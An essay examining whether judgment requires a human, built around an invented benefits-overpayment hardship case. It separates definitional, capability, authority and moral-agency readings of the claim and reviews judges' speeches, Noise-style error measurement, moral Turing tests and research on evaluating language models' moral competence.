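# Does judgment require a human? Ways to test the claim

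## What judgment is, and who says it needs a human

Judgment is reaching a verdict on a particular case that no rule or calculation settles, and being able to support that verdict. Courts, hospitals, schools and benefits offices depend on it. Language models (AI systems trained to continue text, then to follow instructions and solve problems) can now draft legal claims and argue about moral problems, and many judges and philosophers have responded that judgment requires a human. This is the uniqueness claim. Some people who make it mean that machines lack the ability to judge, others mean that machines lack the authority, and many do not say which.

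In an invented example, the hardship case, a benefits office has paid a claimant £2,400 too much. An officer may waive the debt if repaying it would cause "exceptional hardship", a phrase the rule does not define. The claimant's wages vary from week to week, and she cares for a sick brother. The overpayment arose because she failed to report a pay rise for five months.

The officer calculates the sum owed by taking what the office paid in each of the five months, subtracting what it should have paid, and adding up the differences. Anyone with the payslips and the table of rates will get £2,400. But arithmetic does not settle whether to waive the debt. Irregular wages may make repayment by instalments unworkable, or may only mean that the instalments have to vary. Caring for a brother is hard, but many claimants care for someone, and the rule requires exceptional hardship. Five months of silence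 could be dishonesty, or the muddle of a person whose pay changes every week, and it is arguable whether fault has any bearing on hardship. Two careful officers could read the same file and disagree without either making an identifiable mistake.

People often confuse judgment with four other things. Calculation derives an answer that the inputs already fix, as when the officer totals the overpayment. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as that this claimant will probably miss a payment by March. A preference is what somebody would like, and an officer may dislike chasing carers for money. A decision is the act of settling on a course, with or without reasoning. An office with a backlog could waive every tenth debt by lot and would have decided each case. Judgment may draw on any of these. But the prediction about March does not settle whether a missed payment amounts to exceptional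 hardship, and an officer's fondness for carers is not a good enough reason to waive the debt.

### Four meanings of the word

Immanuel Kant described judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. He argued that no further rule could replace this ability, since someone would have to apply that rule too. He later described a second form of judgment, in which a person starts with the case and looks for a general idea that fits it. An officer with a settled understanding of "exceptional hardship" uses the first form to decide whether a claimant qualifies. An officer who has to work out what the phrase should cover, based on this claimant and others like her, is doing something closer to the second.

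Aristotle's nearest word is *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. A person who has it deliberates well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not just about a limited end such as health. Practical wisdom is partly a matter of character, of caring about the right things, so anyone who uses "judgment" in this sense will want to know whether a machine cares about the right things as well as how well it handles files.

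Psychologists who study judgment usually use the word to mean an estimate of how likely something is, how much of it there is, or how long it will take. They can often check the estimate against what happened. In this sense machines have had judgment for decades, because simple statistical formulas were estimating the risk of default or relapse long before anyone built a language model.

Lawyers also use "judgment" to mean a court's official ruling. A badly reasoned ruling can still bind the parties until a higher court sets it aside.

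Arguments about AI go wrong when they switch between these meanings. A good forecasting record does not show practical wisdom, and the fact that only courts hand down judgments does not show that only people can weigh evidence. The definition at the start stays closest to Kant and adds that a judgment must be supported. It leaves out both "human" and "official", which keeps open the question of whether a judge must be either.

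### Who makes the claim

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that judging is "an inherently human business". Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* gives his three reasons: AI cannot empathise with people and their failings; what judges do "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic", because impression and moral and emotional response also matter; and people will not accept an adverse decision from a machine as readily as from a person. Unlike the other two, the third reason is a prediction about how losing parties will react. Researchers could check it, and it might stop being true. Even if it remained true, it would not show that the machine had decided badly.

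Serving judges have said similar things. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, report three focus groups held in 2025 with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One judge said of the evaluative judgment at the end of a case: "I don't think AI could do that. No, I hope not." Another thought that a decision to take children away from their family should be a human one as a matter of principle, even if AI would do it better. The first remark expresses a belief and a hope about what AI can do, while the second would hold whatever AI could do. Twelve judges are too few to represent a whole judiciary, and the need for judgment was not their only test of where AI belongs. One of them saw a place for a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool in a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see one where somebody faces prison. The hardship case falls between those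 two and does not closely resemble either.

Chakravarti, a professor of government at Wesleyan University who studies juries, wrote in The Conversation in May 2026 that AI systems "cannot perform the task of jurors". Her reasons concern doubt and taking responsibility for a punishment. She draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who died in 2025 and provided much of this debate's vocabulary. Smith's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes the claim, in a heading, that AIs "don't have the faculty of judgment". In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he used "reckoning" for the calculative kind of rationality that computers excel at. He saw judgment as dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

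Smith's claim was narrower than Chakravarti's. He held that nobody working on AI had even begun to deal with what building judgment would involve, which leaves open the possibility that someone could. He also wrote before chatbots existed in their present form, so his verdict may no longer hold. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) quotes the remark and adds that it remains true. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2023) calls Smith's conception of judgment highly idealized and doubts that it tells anyone when to use AI as clearly as he thought. If tired officers and distracted jurors also fall short of the ideal, then a machine's falling short of it is not by itself a reason to prefer a human.

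The claim also appears outside law. Likierman, a professor at London Business School, makes it about business in *Good news for human beings*. He expects AI to make the human contribution clearer in choices that lack precedent, involve unusual trade-offs or rest on too little data. He adds that such choices are most of what senior managers do and the reason they earn so much.

### Who doubts it

The most senior judge in the English courts to doubt the uniqueness claim is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech given in Edinburgh, Vos (2026) said that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges". He went a little further in Sydney four months later. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects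 machine decisions to prove in time "as or more reliable than human decisions". But he does not want courts to impose such decisions on anyone who has not given informed consent. He therefore rejects the uniqueness claim about ability, at least for routine work, but still accepts a version of it about who should have the authority to decide.

Vos is forecasting, and he concedes that most countries have neither built nor tested the models this would require. His examples are also among the parts of a judge's work closest to calculation: damages for personal injury, or the value of a minority shareholding. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports a similar example from the High Court judge Joanna Smith, who told a London conference in June 2026 that AI could decide straightforward traffic or parking disputes. Somebody could agree with both judges and still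 think that deciding what counts as "exceptional hardship" needs a person.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) extends the doubt to moral reasoning. It suggests that a language model may come near an impartial standpoint that no single person could reach, because a person has only one life and one social position, while the model has learned from the writing of people in many positions and occupies none of them. The paper presents this as a research program, not a finding. It also grants that a model's makers shape it through the texts they select, the annotators they hire and the product they want to sell, so the model may be less impartial than its range of sources suggests.

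AI developers apply the word "judgment" to machines. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution*, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, favours cultivating "good values and judgment" over strict rules. Anthropic's reason is that judgment can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, and it accepts that this makes Claude less predictable. *Claude’s new constitution*, also from Anthropic, summarises the aim as a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", which sounds much like Aristotle. Stating this aim is not evidence that Anthropic has achieved it.

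### How a language model reaches a verdict

Suppose the officer gives the hardship file to a current language model and asks whether to waive the debt. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of computation then adjust each list based on the others, so that the numbers for "hardship" come to reflect the brother, the wages and the unreported pay rise. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later they adjust it with examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers and, for problems whose answers can be checked, rewards for correct ones. Current models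 usually also write out reasoning before they answer. For the hardship file, this might be several pages containing the facts on each side, a reading of "exceptional", an objection to that reading and an alternative. Each token of reasoning becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the probabilities of "waive" and "recover" depend on the reasoning as well as the file. Because the program usually picks among likely tokens partly at random, a second run on the same file may produce the opposite answer.

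Some people think this description settles the matter. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, described much of the same process in a June 2026 speech, *Without Fear or Favour*, and concluded that "coherence is not judgment" (Sharp, 2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the argument more technically. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which an apparent conclusion is only the place where the walk stops and the program never assesses whether anything is true. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in sights and social signals to weighing values, and argue that language models do something different at every stage.

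The argument proves less than it seems to. Picking the next token is only the last step. Any weighing of the hardship file would have to happen earlier, in the computation that sets the probabilities, and the picture of a walk leaves that computation out. A description of the officer's nerve cells firing would leave out the weighing too. Later training also rewards correct answers, which ties it to something besides plausibility, although "waive or recover?" has no answer key. The argument does show that a well-written verdict on the hardship case is weak evidence that the model weighed the case well, because training on text produces fluency whether or not it produces anything else.

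Richard Susskind, who has written on law and technology for decades, calls the two camps "process-thinkers" and "outcome-thinkers". According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *How to Think About AI*, process-thinkers care mostly about how AI works and outcome-thinkers about what it can accomplish. Sharp argues from process and Vos from outcomes, which is one reason two senior judges in the same system can describe AI so differently.

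### Four activities and two conditions of status

Lord Briggs, a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, believes that human judges are mainly irreplaceable. But in *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) told his audience that there is an "increasingly urgent need" to identify which human qualities make them so. One way to start is to separate the work a judge does from the qualities a judge may need to have.

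| Part of judgment | What it involves | In the hardship case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting under uncertainty | Working out what the rule means and what happened, when both are unclear | What counts as "exceptional"; why she did not report the pay rise |
| Comparing values | Setting considerations against each other that have no common unit | Relief for a carer against fairness to claimants who reported on time |
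| Justifying | Giving reasons that support the verdict | The letter that explains the decision |
| Responding to challenge | Changing the verdict for a good reason and keeping it against mere insistence | She sends a new bank statement, or she only sends an angrier letter |
| Standing | Having authority, from an institution or by consent, that makes the verdict count | The officer's appointment |
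| Moral agency | Being able to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does | Whether anyone can rightly blame the decider for a callous refusal |

The first four rows are activities that people do well or badly, so a researcher can give officers and machines the same task and compare the results. Standing is different because nobody acquires it by being good at something. Even a careless officer has the authority to cancel the debt, which a neighbour lacks however well they understand the file. Moral agency is harder to place because it is partly a capacity, but no test score alone would show that it makes sense to blame the decider.

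Once judgment is separated into parts, anyone who claims that only humans can judge has to say which part needs a human. Sumption's appeal to empathy, for example, could mean two things. He might mean that a judge without empathy will misread what a debt of £2,400 does to a household like this one. That is a claim about interpretation, and tests could support or refute it. Or he might mean that a person in trouble deserves an answer from someone who can care, which no comparison of verdicts could refute.

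The division is a proposal, and a reader may reject it. Smith probably would have, because he held that commitment to the world is part of all judgment. On his account, a system that did the four activities well without that commitment would still only be reckoning. Others may find the list too short. One judge in Solovey and colleagues' focus groups described seeing that logic was leading toward a result that looked wrong, and the ability to stop in time does not fit neatly into any one row. Passing a separate test of each activity also does not guarantee the ability to combine them on a real claimant's file.

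## Claims true by definition and claims that can be tested

"Judgment requires a human" can be a claim about what the word "judgment" means, what machines can do, who has the right to decide, or who can bear responsibility for deciding. A researcher testing it on the hardship case has to find out which claim the speaker is making, because evidence against one often has no bearing on the others.

If "judgment requires a human" is a definition, then "judgment" names something people do, just as "widow" names a woman whose spouse has died. If an officer and a program read the same file and write identical letters, the officer has judged and the program has not, and no discovery about the program could change that. A critic can only object that people do not use the word this way, or that the definition makes it less useful. The philosopher Antony Flew made a similar argument against religious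 belief. According to *Antony Flew on Religious Language*, he argued that believers who let nothing count as evidence against a belief are not making a claim at all, even a false one.

The capability claim can be tested. Suppose someone holds that software cannot recognise why five months of silence might be innocent. A program that recognises this as reliably as good officers do, over many files, is evidence against the claim. If a program fails, that supports the claim only for that program. Anyone who says that machines will never manage it needs an argument as well as a list of failures.

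If the claim is about authority, it means that only a human has, or should have, the standing to cancel the debt. "Has" and "should have" need different evidence. A statute that authorized a program to waive overpayments would refute the first version but not the second. Some reasons for the second are factual, such as Lord Sumption's prediction about losing parties. But someone who thinks citizens have a right to a human decision, however good the alternative, needs a moral or political argument.

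If the claim is about moral agency, the claimant's case needs a decider who can act for moral reasons and be held responsible. An opponent could argue that some machine has this capacity, but that is difficult to show while people disagree about what would count as evidence of it. Or the opponent could argue that the decider doesn't need this capacity as long as somebody, such as the head of the benefits office, answers for the result. Experience of how well such arrangements work would then be relevant, though it might not satisfy someone who thinks the decider must be the one who can be blamed.

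### How one reading turns into another

Flew also described the best-known way of protecting a claim from contrary evidence. In his story, which The Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* quotes, a patriotic Scot reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup, in south-east London, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. The following Sunday, the same newspaper reports worse behaviour by a man in Aberdeen. This disproves the reader's claim, so he now declares that no *true* Scotsman would do it. No evidence can refute the new claim, because he will not count anyone who does such things as a true Scotsman, but it no longer describes how Scots behave.

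The same thing could happen in the benefits office. A manager says that software cannot judge hardship because it would never realise that caring for a brother rules out evening shifts. A colleague runs the software on old files and finds that it picks out such constraints as often as experienced officers do. The manager replies that this is only pattern-matching, and that real judgment takes a person. A month later the manager tells a meeting that the office should not use the software for hardship cases, since it has no judgment. The people at the meeting take this as a warning that the software would decide badly. But the manager gave up that claim after the test on the old files, and is now only choosing to reserve the word "judgment" for people.

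The last step works because "judgment" is a word of praise. In 1938 the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson named this technique persuasive definition. A speaker changes what a familiar word describes but keeps its emotional force, and so redirects people's attitudes. CNRS's *Persuasive Definition* gives his example, in which one person says that a mutual friend lacks culture, having had little education and read few books. Another replies that the friend is deeply cultured, because culture is really a matter of imagination and sensitivity. The second speaker has redefined the word so that its praise applies to the friend.

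CNRS adds, in criticism of Stevenson, that the first speaker has also picked one meaning of a vague word, and that this meaning looks like the plain truth only because it is traditional. So people who define judgment as human may be defining persuasively, but so may a company that says its product has judgment. The company benefits from the word's good reputation, so its customers should ask what the product does.

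The readings are easiest to confuse when the claim concerns accountability. *Heavy is the Head*, an essay on AI in business decisions, distinguishes three things people mean when they say that AI lacks judgment: it lacks context, it does not reason like a brain, or it is not accountable. The essay treats only the third as a problem that more data cannot fix. It cites Roman law, under which a judge who gave an improper or corrupt verdict had to compensate the injured party. But it also acknowledges that when a driverless car kills somebody, the person who answers for it was not behind the wheel. That example supports the view that some person must answer for a verdict, but it does not show that the same person must have reached it.

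### A human mind as the measuring instrument

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) examines how much people differ when they judge the same case. It defines judgment as "measurement in which the instrument is a human mind". Read literally, this stipulation excludes machines without any examination of them. It is natural in a book about people's errors, but the book does not seem to rely on it, since the subtitle, *A Flaw in Human Judgment*, would be repetitive if all judgment were human.

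Their argument about error does not need it. Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, explained the central equation to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average (their standard deviation). Suppose five officers estimate how many months a claimant will take to repay a debt. They guess 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, and the claimant takes 20. The average guess is 18, so the bias is −2, and its square is 4. The guesses lie 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 months from their average, and the squares of those distances average 8, which is the noise squared. The errors against the true figure are 6, 4, 2, 0 and 2 months, and their squares average 12, the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. Five programs that made the same guesses would have the same bias and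 noise. The authors apply the idea to a machine in passing on Character Lab's *Noise* page, where they ask readers to time five laps of ten seconds without looking at the phone and remark that the phone's timing has a little noise too.

Even where nobody knows the right answer, as with "exceptional hardship", an organisation can measure the noise by giving the same cases to several people who do the same job and seeing how much their answers differ. Nesterak cites an example from the book, in which executives at an insurance company expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same case. The actual figure was about 55 percent. An office could run the same audit on software.

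Kahneman made that comparison himself when he told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that algorithms have the advantage of being noise-free because they give the same answer to the same problem twice. That is true of the fixed scoring formulas psychologists have long studied, but not generally true of language models, whose answers can change from run to run. So the equation can now be applied to language models, though the definition would rule that out.

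Kahneman also described to Frueh a tradition among judges that defines justice as whatever an experienced and ethical individual decides with full knowledge of the circumstances. This definition protects people's judgments from evidence, much as the other kind excludes machines. Under it, two judges who give one year and seven years for the same crime are both right. This tradition may help explain why judges disliked the US sentencing guidelines, which were introduced in the 1980s and became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that after they became advisory, the noise returned to roughly its earlier level and the judges were happier.

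### The argument that moral judgment is "constitutively personal"

Jesús Torrecilla Pinero gives the definition a philosophical foundation. He argues that moral judgment is "constitutively personal", meaning that being a person's act is part of what it is, and that nobody can therefore delegate it to a machine. Algorithms may help people to deliberate. But to hand them the decision "dissolves the very subject who judges". The argument starts from five axioms, which he sets out in a manifesto, *Foundations for a Critique of Processual Reason* (2026):

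1. Persons and things are different in kind (from Boethius and Aquinas, among others).
2. Moral judgment does not reduce to technical procedure (from Aristotle's contrast between practical wisdom and craft).
3. A person is an end in itself (from Kant).
4. Responsibility is part of what makes someone a moral subject (from Lévinas and Jonas).
5. Persons have the capacity to begin something new (from Hannah Arendt, who called it natality).

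The manifesto derives eight theorems from these, including the one about delegation, and leaves the full demonstrations to a forthcoming book.

Most of the axioms do not exclude machines by themselves. The axiom that a person is an end in itself forbids the office to treat the claimant merely as a sum to recover, whether a human or a machine decides. The axiom about technical procedure rules out deciding hardship by checklist, even if a human officer fills it in. It would rule out a language model only if everything the model does counts as technical procedure, and that claim about how machines work inside needs its own defence. A judge might need responsibility and the capacity to begin something new, but the axioms about them do not settle who has them.

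The conclusion depends on the distinction between persons and things. Suppose the officer goes on leave and passes the hardship file to a colleague. The first officer stops judging the case, but nobody would say that the judging subject has dissolved, because the colleague now judges it. If passing the file to a program is different, the reason must be that the program is not a someone. The axiom separates persons from things, but Torrecilla Pinero's argument also needs the premise that every program is a thing. A reader could accept all five axioms and still ask whether some future machine would be a person or a thing.

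*Normative Principles for the Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which also concludes that moral judgment belongs only to humans, does try to supply that premise. It holds that artificial systems lack substantial unity, conscious inner life and genuine intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are really about something). People can at least argue about whether a system has these properties, although none is easy to detect from outside.

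*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects the division itself. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, often to solve a governance problem. On this account, a society could give an AI system some of these rights and responsibilities without the rest. Society would then decide whether a program may judge hardship, which makes this a question about authority. Torrecilla Pinero could answer that conferring a status on a thing does not make it a person, just as registering a company does not give it a conscience. Measuring how well programs decide would not settle this disagreement.

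One part of his argument can be tested. He cites risk scores in criminal justice and AI-steered decisions about healthcare coverage as signs that optimisation tends to displace judgment. Researchers could check whether officers who see a tool's recommendation still read the file. If many stop, an office would have good reason to restrict the tool, even if it accepted none of the axioms.

### Sir Geoffrey Vos's reasons for keeping human judges

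Vos expects machines to match human judges on routine cases, so his reasons for keeping human judges are unlikely to rest on a definition. Vos (2025) gave three reasons in *What a difference a year makes*. In April 2026 he said in Edinburgh that there were essentially five, drawing on an earlier speech to law teachers in Exeter.

| Reason | Reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *October 2025* | | |
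| A court is the last resort, and after an appeal a mistake usually stands | Authority | A dependable way to correct machine errors |
| Machines will "arguably" never fully mimic human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight | Capability | Machines that do what good judges use these qualities for |
| A machine's decision reflects the state of intelligence at one moment, without developing human thought | Capability | Machines that respond well to new rulings and changed attitudes |
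| *April 2026* | | |
| Humans will need to make the final appeal decisions about basic legal rights | Authority | An argument that people lose nothing they are owed when a machine decides |
| Humans are crucial to developing legal principles as society changes | Capability | Machine-drafted principles that judges rate as highly as human ones, without knowing the source |
| People need human help to understand and accept machine decisions | Capability, but to explain and reassure | People who understand and accept them as readily without that help |
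| Justice depends on public confidence as much as on exact outcomes | Authority | Equal or greater confidence in machine decisions |
| People will still need lawyers to explain complexity | Capability, but to explain | Clients who learn as much from a machine's explanation |

None of the eight claims is a definition, and none depends on moral agency. Two concern the help people need around a decision, and could be true even if machines made every decision well.

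Some of the other arguments are weaker than they look. A human judge's mistake also stands once the appeals have run out, so the argument about last resort needs a further reason why a machine's mistake would be worse. Idiosyncrasy is an odd quality to ask a machine to copy. Kahneman would count much of it as noise, and Vos speaks of judges whose idiosyncrasies "we cannot predict" and only the Court of Appeal can correct. Vos (2026) also recalls, in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, the irritable judges of the past, whose erratic decisions probably attracted no more appeals than those of their steadier colleagues. That supports his view that people sometimes accept poor decisions from a system they trust, but it also means that their confidence is poor evidence of good judging.

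The worry about a machine stuck at one moment has two parts. The first is that it would apply outdated law, but courts can give a program new rulings and developers can retrain it. The second is Vos's fear that people may lose the ability to check what machines decide, and with it their influence on future law. Better machines would make this loss more likely, so passing a test of capability would not relieve the fear, and this part belongs with the reasons about authority.

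### When a definition may say who must act

Some definitions rightly specify who has to do a thing. Only the person bound by a promise can make it. If a neighbour who knows the claimant well announces that the claimant will repay £50 a month, the claimant has promised nothing, even if the forecast is accurate. Similarly, only the injured party can forgive an injury. A defender of the uniqueness claim can fairly ask why judgment should be different.

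A promise without a promisor obligates nobody, so having a promisor is essential to the practice. The definition of judgment in *Noise* includes a human mind, but removing it would leave the arithmetic of error unchanged. Also, "the promisor" names a role, which need not be filled by a human. Companies make promises through their staff, and nobody thinks a loan agreement fails because the bank is not a human being. If judgment resembles promising, it too may require someone in a particular role, such as an appointed officer, and a separate argument would have to show that only humans can fill that role.

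Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains a condition of this sort. It entitles people to an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law", and Vos calls it a critical question whether a machine's decision could ever come from one. He reports that some people think it could, but many more think it could not. The question is partly about the meaning of "tribunal", but the answer would determine whether a person has had the hearing they are entitled to.

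Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, gives a standard for telling fair redefinitions from unfair ones. The speaker must be open about the theory behind the new meaning, keep the core of the old one, and explain why the new meaning should have the old word. Astronomers who followed Copernicus changed the definition of "planet", but they could still point to the same lights in the sky. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew’s No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, similarly argues that "true" can be harmless in discussions of how to classify something. A biologist who says that whales are not true fish has reasons, such as their lungs, that do not depend on winning the argument.

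By that standard, Torrecilla Pinero does fairly well, because he publishes his axioms and names the philosophers behind them. But he has yet to explain why the word "judgment" should belong only to persons, when he could call what persons do "personal judgment" and use "judgment" for whatever else weighs a case and supports a verdict. The manager in the benefits office does badly because the manager changed the word's meaning without telling anyone.

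### Rules for a fair test

The rules below apply to the capability claim. No test score would settle claims about authority and moral agency, but people who make those claims can still say in advance whether they would change their minds if machines made better decisions.

Testers should write down the task, the scoring and the pass mark before anyone sees a machine's answers. This prevents anyone from redefining judgment afterwards to exclude a machine that passed, which would be a case of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. If a test turns out to have missed something important, it makes sense to improve it, but the testers should say what it missed, and people should have to take the new version too.

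The test should not mention species or material, because conditions such as "has a brain" and "was born" only restate the conclusion. It can include empathy if the testers describe what empathy enables an officer to do, such as seeing that a fixed instalment of £100 would leave this household short in a month with few shifts. Conditions about a judge's life history need particular care. Requiring a judge of hardship to have once been in debt would also rule out an officer from a comfortable family, and few offices would take hardship files away from that officer.

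A test of judgment must be one that people can fail. If every human passes automatically, it only checks whether the candidate is human. Consistency is a good example of a test people can fail, since the insurance underwriters were far less consistent than their own executives expected.

Finally, people who are already good judges should be able to pass the test, working from the same file as the machine. If they cannot, the bar is higher than the one any court or office uses when it lets people decide. Choosing these people is hard because reputation is not enough. Kahneman told Frueh that experience makes people more confident even when they never learn whether they were right, because they find themselves agreeing with their own earlier decisions, and that some become respected experts without any objective feedback. A benefits office might instead choose officers whose refusals usually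 survive appeal and whose letters both managers and claimants' advisers find fair. If those officers failed, the testers should suspect the test before the officers. Anyone who thinks judgment cannot be divided into parts can apply the same rules to whole files.

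## Why matching human verdicts is not enough

Once an office has picked out its good officers, the simplest test of a program is to give it files they have already decided and count how often it reaches the same verdict. This test is easy to run and doesn't require an agreed theory of judgment, but a high count can be very weak evidence that the program has judgment.

Suppose good officers waived the debt in 10 files out of 100. A program that recovers every debt, without reading anything, agrees with them on 90 files. A better program also waives 10 debts, 7 of them for the same claimants as the officers, and agrees on 94. The scores look similar. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, separates them by allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side waives:

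kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the program that never waives, chance agreement is already 0.90, so kappa is 0. For the better program, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67.

Kappa doesn't correct for the officers' own faults. If they are harsher on young men, a program scores higher by copying that prejudice than by avoiding it. A program may also match the officers for a bad reason, such as favoring long letters because the claimants who got waivers tended to write them. It would score well as long as that pattern held, but would wrongly refuse someone in real hardship who wrote only three lines.

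### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, in which a machine does well if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it into a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about right and wrong and the machine passes if the judge cannot identify it. But the judge might identify a machine because its answers were better than the person's. So they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good.

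Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, objected that the test relies on imitation, so a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or with inadequate reasoning. They preferred verification, in which engineers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly so that outsiders could check how it decides. This would suit a benefits program made of written rules, but it suits a language model badly because training does not produce a list of norms for an inspector to read. The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

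Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 US adults compared the answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

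Scores could range from −10, for someone who preferred the machine every time, to +10. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement and −1.4 for overall quality. A person who sided with GPT-4 on six acts and with the student on four would score −2, so the preference was clear but not overwhelming. The two sources did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test even though it had passed the comparative one.

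This test was fairly easy to do well on. Most people can easily see that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly comparing explanations, and the human explanations came from an introductory philosophy class. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the human passages' 324, even though the researchers had capped their length. Participants most often cited length and word choice as the clues that helped them identify the computer's passages, and longer answers may also have seemed more thoughtful.

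Researchers have since compared AI with stronger human opponents. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026) that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says the best current models are probably better than the median human at moral reasoning, and recommends that doubters ask one about a moral problem. This is a comparative test with only one judge, who knows which answer came from the machine.

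Such impressions may be correct, but Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* of "linguistic pareidolia", the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language much as people see faces in clouds. A panel that reads letters from the benefits office can report which ones it finds wise, but it cannot tell from them whether the writer would have noticed the brother if the claimant had mentioned him only once.

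### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while an anxious student may know the material and still fail.

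The distinction is central to *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. The team includes May and researchers from Google DeepMind, which builds such models. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Their definition of competence is stricter than Millière and Rathkopf's because it specifies what the good answers must rest on. They identify three obstacles to testing for moral competence.

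The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have learned from text that includes the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a model may answer a familiar dilemma well by recalling that text. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, which use new cases designed so that a model will fail if it only predicts what people want to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family tree, a situation so rarely written about that a model has little text to copy.

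The second obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations bear on a case at once and their importance depends on context. As UAB Reporter explains, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers can add or remove both kinds of detail in a question. A competent model should take the party into account and ignore the day. Testers should also vary the wording and format, since researchers have found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

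Moral pluralism is harder to deal with, because norms differ between cultures and better test questions can't remove the difference. Haas and colleagues call for a new standard for AI used around the world, and suggest that writing tests for particular cultures may take an international effort. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes dropping the human baseline and checking whether a model's judgments meet certain structural conditions before anyone chooses which values it should follow. That would avoid favouring one culture's answers, but judgments can be consistent with one another and still be cruel.

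May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but thinks that future ones might. He also argues in his paper that nobody has yet built adequate tests for it, which is a reason to hold the first view tentatively. Without such tests, confident denials of moral competence are as poorly supported as confident claims of moral expertise.

### What researchers have been testing

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75%), researchers scored the models' verdicts against a reference answer, which might come from paid online workers or from experts. Researchers considered whether a verdict was reasonable, whether or not it matched the reference answer, in only 10 papers (15%). They examined consistency across similar cases or repeated questions in 28 (41%) and the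 quality of the reasoning in 27 (39%). None of the papers checked whether a model had actually based its verdict on the reasons it gave.

Snoswell and colleagues think a reference answer is usually the wrong standard, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would rather test for what people expect of one another: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons, consistency, and understandable mistakes. This seems right for the hardship case, since a test that marks one of two careful officers wrong measures little more than whose answer was used as the key. But an office still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and people will disagree about that too.

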